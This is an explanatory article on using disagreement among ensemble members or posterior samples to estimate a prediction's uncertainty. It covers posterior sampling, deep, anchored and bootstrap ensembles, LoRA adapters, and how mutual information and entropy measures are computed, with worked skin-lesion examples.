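# Using disagreement among plausible models to decide when to trust a prediction

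## Average confidence and disagreement among models

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means attaching to each prediction a measure of how far a user can trust it. One family of methods does this by comparing several models that fit the available data about equally well. An engineer runs all of them on the same input and measures how much their predictions differ. If the predictions diverge, the available data don't determine the answer. Users commonly treat agreement as a reason to accept the prediction, and much of the research in this area concerns when they are right to do so.

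Interest in measuring uncertainty comes partly from systems whose mistakes can injure people. In May 2016, the perception system of a car with assisted driving mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the driver died. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, suggested that the system might have avoided the crash if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that error. Gal (2016), in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of a doctoral thesis, proposed that a car in that situation alert the driver to take over the steering. These are conjectures, and a measure of disagreement would have helped only if the models being compared had differed about the trailer.

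### From one classifier to several

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each possible class, here malignant or benign. With two classes, one number is enough because the probabilities add up to 1. The output depends on the values of the classifier's parameters, and a neural network may have millions of parameters or more. Training adjusts these values to give high probability to the correct labels in a set of examples. Usually many different sets of values do this about equally well, and models that make similar predictions on the examples can make different predictions on a new photograph.

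Bayesian statistics treats this leftover freedom as a matter of probability. Before training, a prior distribution gives a weight to every setting of the parameters, written θ. The training data D then change the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)

Each setting's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the observed labels, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. These weights form the posterior, a probability distribution over models. Simeone and Romano (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that a wide posterior signals too few training samples. As data accumulate, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the setting within the chosen family of models that best fits the true distribution. If no setting in the family is correct, the posterior can still become narrow around a wrong one.

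Nobody can compute the posterior of a large neural network exactly, so practitioners draw approximate samples from it or train an ensemble, a set of models for the same task whose predictions they compare or average. In the most common version, the deep ensemble, all the networks have the same architecture and training data. *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes them as differing only in their random seeds, which control things such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Each posterior sample or separately trained network is called a member.

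With M members, the average prediction for class y on input x is the plain mean of their probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_M)]

The average confidence is the probability that the models' average prediction gives to its most likely class. Suppose four models put the probability of malignancy at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average prediction is 0.2 for malignant and 0.8 for benign, so the average confidence is 0.8.

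### Three inputs

Three invented photographs show what the average keeps and what it discards. The figures are the probabilities of malignancy from an ensemble of four.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average prediction (malignant) | Average confidence | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
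| C (in truth benign) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

On input A, every member gives a 0.5 probability of malignancy. If half of all lesions that look like this one are malignant, then 0.5 is the right answer and is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency.

Input B has the same average prediction and confidence, but two members put the probability that the lesion is malignant near 1 and two put it near 0. Users of ensembles hope to see this pattern on an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input that the training data did not cover. Gal gives the example of a website that has learned to tell dog breeds apart and then receives a photograph of a cat. Parameter settings that give similar predictions for dogs won't necessarily do so for cats.

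A user who looks only at the average cannot tell A from B. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with a coin. Each model is a possible bias of the coin, from "never heads" to "always heads". Someone who considers every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who is certain that the coin is fair. But they should respond differently to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the first person's probability of heads rises to 2/3 after one toss that lands heads and to 11/12 after ten heads in a row, while the second person's stays at one half.

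The same calculation separates A from B. If the four members start with equal weight and a biopsy finds the lesion in B malignant, each member's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to malignancy, either 0.95 or 0.05. After rescaling, the two members that predicted 0.95 have 95% of the total weight, and the average prediction for another lesion just like B rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. A biopsy on A would change neither the weights nor the average prediction, because every member gave the result the same probability.

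Both measures fail on input C. The average confidence is 0.99 and the members agree perfectly that the lesion is malignant, but it is benign. Confident mistakes by single networks are well known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%. On C, all four members make the same mistake, and reweighting them does not correct it. A biopsy that finds the lesion benign multiplies all four weights by 0.01, but rescaling restores them, so the average prediction stays at 0.99. Training again with the new label might produce better members, but the agreement among these four gives no reason to order the biopsy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call this part of the uncertainty "invisible" to the ensemble.

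### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual names for the difference between A and B are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gal traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is what we attribute to noise in the outcome, and it would remain even if we knew the right model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right.

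Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the toss, but they can look up the word in a dictionary (it means head), while no reference book can tell them how the coin will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while her estimate of 20% for another day may be unreliable because she lacks data.

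Input A looks like the certain forecast of 50%, and B looks like ignorance of the word. But agreement is a less reliable sign of knowledge than the standard terms suggest, because all four members could give 0.5 on an input about which they lack the same knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between the model that training produced and the best model in the chosen family, and model uncertainty concerns the gap between that best model and the ideal predictor. Models sampled from a single family can reflect only approximation uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider model uncertainty very difficult to capture, let alone quantify.

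The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs. In one of their illustrations, two classes overlap when the classifier has only one feature, so part of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, which shows that this part was aleatoric only relative to the single-feature input.

Researchers usually describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. In the most quoted wording of this claim, Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data". Jain and Bates draw the practical consequence that high epistemic uncertainty suggests collecting more training examples of the same kind, whereas high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data, such as another measurement on each case.

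Kendall and Gal supported the claim by training a network to estimate the distance of each pixel in a photograph, using a quarter, a half and then all of the Make3D training set. On test images from the same collection, average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485). The fully trained network's epistemic variance rose to 4.87 on indoor scenes from a different collection. These results fit the standard account. The results of a companion experiment, in which networks labelled the objects in street scenes, fit less well, because epistemic uncertainty on indoor scenes was slightly higher after training on four times as much street data. Whether "reducible" can serve as the definition of "epistemic" is disputed, and Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that it cannot.

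### How the idea developed

The mathematics came from the design of experiments and is older than the neural networks it is now applied to. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment, given what they believed beforehand. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, so the measure does not depend on how the result will be used.

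MacKay (1992) brought this approach to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. The paper considers a learner that can choose its next measurement, and scores each candidate by how informative it is expected to be. It gives three such scores, which differ in what the learner wants information about. All three assume that the space of hypotheses is correct, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". The assumption may have failed for Input C.

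The form now in general use is the work of Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They began with the natural objective, which is to pick the input whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Computed directly, this requires a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive, as well as the entropy (Shannon's measure of unpredictability) of a distribution over a very large number of parameters. Houlsby and colleagues observed that the quantity is the mutual information between the parameters and the unknown label, and that mutual information is symmetrical. One can therefore compute it from the side of the label:

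mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − mean entropy of the members' own predictions

Both terms on the right involve only the classes, of which there may be just two, and the same posterior can be used for every candidate. The score is high where the average is uncertain but the individual members are confident, as on input B, and it is zero on input A. Houlsby and colleagues described it as a search for inputs on which the parameters disagree most about the outcome, and named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. An older criterion, maximum entropy sampling, in effect uses only the entropy of the average prediction. In classification, it can keep selecting inputs near the boundary between classes, where the outcome is noisy and another label adds little information.

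Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, which have a tractable approximate posterior. Gal made the approach practical for deep networks by extracting uncertainty estimates from networks that engineers were already training, and presented total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017), Gal and colleagues estimated the BALD score for image classifiers, with a case study on cancer diagnosis. In the same year, Kendall and Gal built vision models that estimate both kinds of uncertainty at once. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith and colleagues credit these three works by Gal and his coauthors with making the two terms popular in machine learning, but also say that the works used each term for several distinct quantities.

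### Three uses

If a system must answer every query and can do nothing else, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this argument, and it holds for inputs A and B because the best available bet is the same for both. The distinction becomes useful when the system can take some other action.

One such action is to withhold the answer. In selective prediction, a system answers only the inputs that meet an uncertainty threshold and sends the rest to a person or to a slower, better model. Which inputs it answers depends on the measure of uncertainty. A rule that requires an average confidence of 0.9 withholds answers for A and B. A rule that requires the members to lie within 0.1 of one another withholds an answer for B but answers A, where any answer is no better than a coin toss. Both rules answer C.

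Disagreement can also limit an optimiser, a procedure that searches a large set of candidates, such as molecules or plans of action, for the one with the highest predicted score. The search tends to find candidates that the model overrates, because an overestimated score moves a candidate up the ranking. A designer can subtract a penalty for disagreement from each score, or exclude candidates on which the members differ too much. This is harder than selective prediction, because the members must disagree on the inputs that the search picks out, which may be unlike anything in the training data. A candidate of type C, which all the members overrate, incurs no penalty.

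The oldest use of disagreement, and the one Lindley and MacKay had in mind, is choosing what data to collect. Labels cost money, and a laboratory that can afford only one biopsy learns more from B than from A. This use depends entirely on the claim that epistemic uncertainty is reducible, because a high disagreement score is worth acting on only if the new label will bring the models into agreement. Ranking inputs by this score also puts C level with A at the bottom of the list, although the ensemble most needs correcting on C.

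## Obtaining a set of plausible models

All three uses depend on how the engineer obtains the members, because members can disagree only about what that procedure lets vary. If every network learns from the same systematically mislabelled photographs, the networks will tend to learn the same mistake, however many there are.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) divides epistemic uncertainty by its cause. Model uncertainty, a term from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, comes from the limits of the chosen family of models. Data variability is how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on another dataset from the same source. Procedural variability is how much it would change if the data stayed the same and only the random elements of training, such as the initial weights, were different. The methods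 below vary the weights, the data or the random seed, but not the family of models.

### Sampling from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the space of parameter settings so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They require only the product of the prior and the likelihood, which a computer can evaluate for any setting.

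Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current parameter setting as a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings. It gives the particle a random push and follows its frictionless path in many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set at each step. It then accepts the new setting with a probability that corrects for the error from taking finite steps, and otherwise keeps the old one. HMC repeats this process many times. The user discards the early settings, which still depend on the starting point, and keeps the later ones as members of the set.

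HMC takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run it on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps. Three separate runs, or chains, produced 720 usable models and took as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. They meant this as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, but it is still approximate. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, one chain showed nearly as much variety as all three together, but for some individual weights the chains clearly sampled from different distributions.

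On some test images, some HMC members gave the true label a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0, as with input B. Their average prediction was also more accurate than that of a deep ensemble of 50 networks. But when Izmailov and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, HMC did worst of the methods they compared, and on heavy corruptions even a single ordinary network did better. A faithful posterior describes uncertainty under a particular prior and architecture, and can still predict badly on inputs unlike the training data.

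Stochastic-gradient samplers cut the cost by computing each slope from a small batch of examples. Many of them build on the Langevin update, which Simeone and Romano give as

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇ log p(θₖ | D) + √(2η) ξₖ

Here η is the step size and ξₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term, ordinary training would move the parameters towards their most probable setting. The noise keeps the parameters moving, and the user saves them at intervals. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses this update with small batches, and stochastic gradient HMC adds momentum.

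Mini-batch samplers are biased because they usually omit the accept-or-reject step and because small batches add noise. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on ten-dimensional distributions whose correct answers were known. On one of them, the squared bias of SGLD was 0.033 when the gradient noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.189 when it was correlated across parameters, as real batch noise often is. A sampler with exact gradients had a squared bias of 0.0001. A new sampler that rescales the noise reduced the squared bias under correlated noise to 0.055.

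A single chain yields many members, but neighbouring ones are similar, so the chain has to run for a long time. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), an ordinary training run on CIFAR-10 took about half an hour, while a stochastic-gradient sampling run took about four and a half hours. Many practitioners now start several chains from separately trained networks. *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials* (2022) gives the total training computation as the computation per update times the number of steps times the number of chains. For a given amount of computation, the user can run more chains, which reach more of the posterior's separate peaks (its modes), or explore longer around each peak.

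It isn't clear that the local exploration is worthwhile. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles whose members were themselves approximate posteriors. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally did as well or better on familiar data. The more elaborate ones did better on out-of-distribution inputs but somewhat worse on familiar data.

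### Working outwards from one trained network

Several cheaper methods start with a single trained network and describe the plausible settings around it.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, from which plausible models can be sampled. Its covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, where F measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights change, λ is the strength of the prior and I is the identity matrix. The sampled models stay close together in directions that the data determine well, where F is large, and spread further in directions that the data do not determine, where only the prior limits them. The method needs no retraining, but F has a row and a column for every parameter, so engineers approximate it or apply the method to only part of the network.

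SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) avoids computing this curvature. The engineer continues training from a good solution at a fairly high, constant learning rate and records the weights at intervals. The engineer then builds a Gaussian, using the average of the recorded weights as its centre and their scatter to set its covariance, and draws models from it. This takes part of an extra training run and storage for some copies of the weights. The scatter depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the data, so the Gaussian may be wider or narrower than the posterior. On five small regression datasets, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC gave the observed outcomes at least as much probability as SWAG did.

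Monte Carlo dropout is even simpler. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network perhaps ten times. Each random selection of units acts as a member of the set. If the network already uses dropout, the only extra computation is the repeated runs. The method has a Bayesian interpretation, but the engineer chooses the dropout rate, and with a fixed rate the selections are as random after a million training examples as after a hundred. More data therefore reduces the spread of outputs only if the network learns to give similar outputs whichever units are off.

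*Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative in which a trained network is trained further on labels it generates itself. The method repeatedly picks a training input, draws a label at random from the network's own prediction and takes a small training step on it. The steps get smaller over time, so the weights drift and then settle. Each independent run settles at different weights and supplies one member of the set. The runs are short, but the user must choose a scale for the steps, which affects how far apart the members end up.

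These methods all describe the posterior near one solution, but it may extend well beyond that. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted a slice of the posterior through three samples from a single HMC chain, the samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks, so a Gaussian around one peak would miss the others.

### Why a deep ensemble is not automatically a posterior sample

A deep ensemble can reach several such peaks because each member trains from a different random start. But ten members need ten times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as a single model, although they can be trained in parallel.

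The members of an ensemble are not necessarily samples from the posterior, though they are often treated that way. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that fine-tune language models, states that ensembles do "in principle" sample from the true posterior, but a model with one parameter shows that this is too strong. Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity four times, each measurement has a noise variance of 1, and the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance is then 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. But every member of an ensemble that fits the quantity by least squares reaches the same estimate, whatever its seed, so the ensemble's variance is 0.

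Neural networks have many good solutions, so the seed affects which one training finds. How often training reaches a given solution depends on the initial weights and the optimiser, and need not match the solution's posterior probability. Training also moves towards a minimum of the loss, whereas a posterior sample may have a higher loss than the nearest minimum. An ensemble of networks trained from different seeds can still be a useful approximation to the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to those of HMC as SGLD's were, and closer than those of standard variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight.

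Anchored training changes the objective so that an ensemble comes closer to the posterior. Ordinary regularisation pulls all members' weights towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, each member instead draws its own random target, or anchor, from the prior and is pulled towards that. In the laboratory example, a member with anchor a minimises

(y₁ − θ)² + (y₂ − θ)² + (y₃ − θ)² + (y₄ − θ)² + (θ − a)²

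and its estimate is (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + a)/5. The anchors have a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of 1/25, or 0.04. This is more than 0 but still too little, because all members use identical measurements. If each member also adds its own random noise of variance 1 to each measurement, the variance becomes 5/25 = 0.2, exactly that of the posterior. The same recipe is exact for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. For neural networks it is an approximation.

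Randomised prior functions act on the output instead of the weights. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks:

prediction(x) = f(x) + β g(x)

The engineer gives g random weights and never trains it, then trains f so that the sum fits the labels. Near the training data, f learns to cancel whatever g contributes. Far from the data, training does not make f cancel g, and because every member has a different g, the members disagree by an amount that β controls. Engineers often combine this method with resampled data or noisy labels, for the same reason as in the anchored example.

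Huang and colleagues derived a formula with a similar structure for extremely wide networks when training pulls the weights towards their initial values. The trained network equals its random initial function plus a correction fitted to the difference between that function and the labels. In this idealised case, the initial function already acts somewhat like g. The trained network would be an exact posterior sample only if the initial functions also followed the prior distribution and noise were again added to the labels.

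With both techniques, how much the members disagree away from the training data depends on an explicit prior, and the engineer has to choose its scale. If plentiful data all support the same wrong answer, as may have happened on input C, the members will still fit that answer and agree.

### Resampling the data

A deep ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so it doesn't capture data variability. The bootstrap simulates this variability by weighting the data differently for each member. In the classic form, the engineer draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, for each member, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

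Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, the retitled 2026 revision of *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, use a smoother version that keeps every example:

1. Draw random positive weights for the n training examples from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of weights that sums to 1 equally likely.
2. Train a model to maximise the weighted log-probability of the labels.
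3. Repeat both steps B times.
4. Compute the mutual information from the B models' predictions, as if they were posterior samples.

Jain and Bates proved that, as the dataset grows, the ratio between the Bayesian mutual information and this bootstrap estimate tends to 1. The proof expands both quantities and finds the same leading term. With two classes, it is

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

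where p is the true probability of one class. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the mutual information does too. The denominator makes the same variation count for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 when p is 0.5 and about 0.026 when p is 0.95.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true process exactly, and the data must be able to identify that setting. The model must also be smooth, with an invertible curvature matrix, and the prior must give positive weight to settings near the true one. Further conditions limit how much the predictions can vary and require training to come very close to the best fit. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and a unique best setting are doubtful for deep networks. Assuming correct specification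 also rules out errors that come from a wrong family of models.

They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the seed, by drawing several reweighted datasets and training a whole ensemble on each. For CIFAR-10, this meant ten ensembles of ten networks, and seeds contributed about five times as much as resampling (the ratio of resampling to seeds was 0.21). Seeds contributed about twice as much as resampling on the other three datasets, with ratios of 0.50 for ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), 0.55 for a set of 900 skin-lesion images and 0.42 for news articles. An ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information was 83% to 94% of the seed component and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96.

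Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets. Their theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Under its assumptions, every training run ends so close to the single best setting that the seed makes a negligible difference, so resampling would account for almost the whole estimate and the members of a deep ensemble would hardly disagree. In the experiments, the seed accounted for most of the estimate, so these networks are far from meeting the conditions under which the theorem links the bootstrap to a posterior. The experiments also don't compare the estimate with the spread of models trained on fresh datasets, which would test it directly. They do establish that the members of a deep ensemble disagree mostly because of randomness in training.

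Whether procedural variability should count as epistemic uncertainty is debatable. Huang and colleagues treat it as noise to remove. They train one extra network to estimate it and subtract the result, and can then build confidence intervals from as few as four networks. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A larger ensemble makes the average prediction more stable, but it doesn't bring its members' predictions closer together, so a disagreement score would stay about the same.

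### Sharing most of the network

Training many large networks often takes too much compute, so engineers let the members share most of their weights. One option is to use a common backbone to turn the input into a list of features, then give each member its own small network, or head, that takes those features as input. Jain and Bates did this for the skin-lesion images, training only two new layers on top of features from a network already trained on other photographs. The backbone then needs to run only once per input. But if the features leave out some detail of a lesion, no head can use it, so the heads' predictions can't differ because of it.

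For language models, the usual shared design is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An engineer can train ten adapters with different seeds or estimate a posterior over the adapter alone. Because adapters change layers throughout the model, each member usually needs a complete run of the model for every prediction.

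### Repeated answers and different language models

A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give several answers to the same question. These answers all come from one setting of the parameters, so they are not separate members of a set of plausible models, and drawing more of them only gives a better estimate of that one model's distribution. The answers may differ every time even when the model lacks no knowledge, as when it is asked to suggest a name for a cat, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time.

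Varied answers can still reveal ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a date may spread its probability over several, but answers can also vary for legitimate reasons. If one model answers "malignant" half the time, those answers don't show whether the case resembles input A or input B. The uncertainty estimation library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the diversity of meaning among repeated answers as a measure of total uncertainty. Separating ignorance from legitimate variety takes a further step, such as comparing the answers to several clarified versions of the question.

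If each model writes its own answer, the answers may differ by chance even when the models have identical output distributions. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) trains several LoRA adapters on one frozen model and avoids this problem by having every adapter assign a probability to each token of the same text, whichever adapter wrote it. In code, most tokens are brackets, indentation and keywords on which the adapters agree, so the method looks for the few positions where they disagree.

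Current Bayesian adapters differ in where they put the randomness. Samplawski and colleagues describe several:

- Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to a finished adapter.
- Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance. The spread therefore depends directly on that tolerance.
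- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during training.
- ScalaBL learns them for only as many numbers as the adapter's rank, for example eight, which saves parameters but confines the members to fewer directions.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) switches parts of the adapter on and off at random, and *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise that depends on the input. When the user doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, *BaLoRA* can run in a deterministic mode that is as fast as ordinary LoRA.

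These methods add little to training time or memory. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost the same memory, compared with about three times the memory for an ensemble. Prediction takes much more computation, because ten members require ten runs of the model. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, most methods used no more memory than a single adapter, since the members can run one after another. Laplace-LoRA used far more, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

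The benefit depends on the task. Samplawski and colleagues adapted a model with 8 billion parameters to Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than a single adapter when there were few training examples, but all methods performed similarly when there were many. On an older benchmark of multiple-choice questions, two Bayesian methods did about as well as temperature scaling, which rescales one model's confidence using a single number learned from separate validation data. A practitioner who only wants calibrated probabilities may need nothing more than temperature scaling. But it produces no second model, so it cannot separate ignorance from noise. A set of adapters also has a limit. It cannot represent much doubt about what the frozen model learned in pretraining, because all the adapters start from the same copy of that model.

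### Choosing a method

A deep ensemble is a reasonable default when there is enough compute to train the network five or ten times. Reweighting the data for each member adds data variability with almost no extra compute. In the table, M is the number of members.

| Method | What differs between members | Main cost | What disagreement can represent | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Weights | Up to millions of epochs | The posterior, under the chosen prior and architecture | Small networks, or as a reference |
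| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Weights | One or more long runs | The posterior near each start, with some bias | A long run is affordable |
| Laplace approximation | Weights | Curvature estimate; sometimes much memory | Uncertainty around one solution | The model is already trained and fairly small |
| SWAG | Weights | Part of an extra training run | The optimiser's scatter around one solution | Training can continue |
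| Monte Carlo dropout | Active units | M runs per prediction | Sensitivity to losing units at the chosen rate | A cheap first attempt |
| Deep ensemble | Seed | M trainings | Training randomness across several solutions | Default for affordable networks |
| Anchored or randomised-prior ensemble | Seed and prior draw, often labels | About M trainings | The same, plus the prior where data are sparse | Unfamiliar inputs matter and the prior's scale is defensible |
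| Bootstrap ensemble | Data weights and seed | M trainings | Data variability and training randomness | Data are scarce |
| Separate heads on a shared backbone | Head weights, seed or data | M small trainings | Doubt about how to use fixed features | The pretrained features suit the task |
| LoRA ensemble or Bayesian adapter | Adapter weights | Light training; M runs per prediction | Doubt about the adaptation, little about pretraining | Large language models with little task data |

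## Computing the uncertainty measures from the samples

The engineer runs an input through all the members and reduces their outputs to one or two numbers. The arithmetic is the same whether the members are posterior samples, dropout runs or separately trained networks. Choosing which numbers to compute is harder, because each one leaves out some differences between the members, and researchers disagree about which number measures epistemic uncertainty.

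### Entropy and mutual information

For a fixed input, write p_m(y) for the probability that member m gives to class y, and p̄(y) for the average prediction. The average confidence is the largest of the values p̄(y). The other standard measures use Shannon's entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the classes y

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and a two-class prediction has an entropy of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits, where one bit equals about 0.693 nats.

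total uncertainty = H(p̄)

expected member entropy = (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)]

mutual information = total uncertainty − expected member entropy

Inputs A and B both have an average prediction of 0.5, so both have a total uncertainty of 0.6931. On A, each member's entropy is also 0.6931, so the mutual information is 0. On B, each member's entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.1985, so the mutual information is 0.6931 − 0.1985 = 0.4946.

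| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Expected member entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |

Mutual information is also an average distance between the members and their average prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

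This is the extra loss, on a logarithmic scale, from predicting with q when the outcomes follow p. It is 0 only if the two are identical. Averaging KL(p_m‖p̄) over the members gives

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln p_m(y) − Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y)

because the members' probabilities for each class average to p̄(y). The first term is minus the expected member entropy and the second adds the total uncertainty, so the result is exactly the mutual information. On B, each member contributes 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.495. The order of the arguments matters, since the divergence from the average to each member is 0.830.

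Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn against treating expected member entropy as the amount of noise in the outcome. It is an estimate that can be too high or too low. For lesion B it is 0.199, but the true value would be 0.693 if half of all lesions like B were malignant, and 0 if all were benign.

### Predicting a quantity

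When the target is a quantity, such as the thickness of a lesion, each member usually gives a predicted mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². The variance of the combined prediction then splits in two:

total variance = mean of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

Suppose four members predict 1.0, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0 mm, each with a noise variance of 0.04 mm². The variance of the predicted means is 0.17 mm², and adding the noise variance gives a total of 0.21 mm². Regression papers typically use the variance of the predicted means as epistemic uncertainty, according to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). Kendall and Gal's figures for pixel distance are variances of this kind.

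Mutual information also works for continuous quantities, but the entropies used to compute it are harder to interpret. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, note that the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and depends on how one measures it. If the four members' predictions are Gaussian, each has an entropy of −0.19 nats in millimetres, and switching to centimetres lowers this by another 2.30 nats. Total uncertainty falls by the same amount, so the mutual information stays the same.

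### What a small number of members hides

Mutual information computed from a few members is too low on average, because it measures their distances to their own average, the point closest to them, instead of to the average over all plausible models. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that for independent samples from a posterior, the expected shortfall equals the expected KL divergence between these two averages. Expected member entropy does not have this bias.

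Suppose half of all plausible models give a lesion a 0.95 probability of malignancy and half give it 0.05. The true mutual information is then 0.495. If we draw two models at random, they give the same probability half the time, which makes the estimate 0, so the average estimate is only 0.247. With four models, the average is 0.380.

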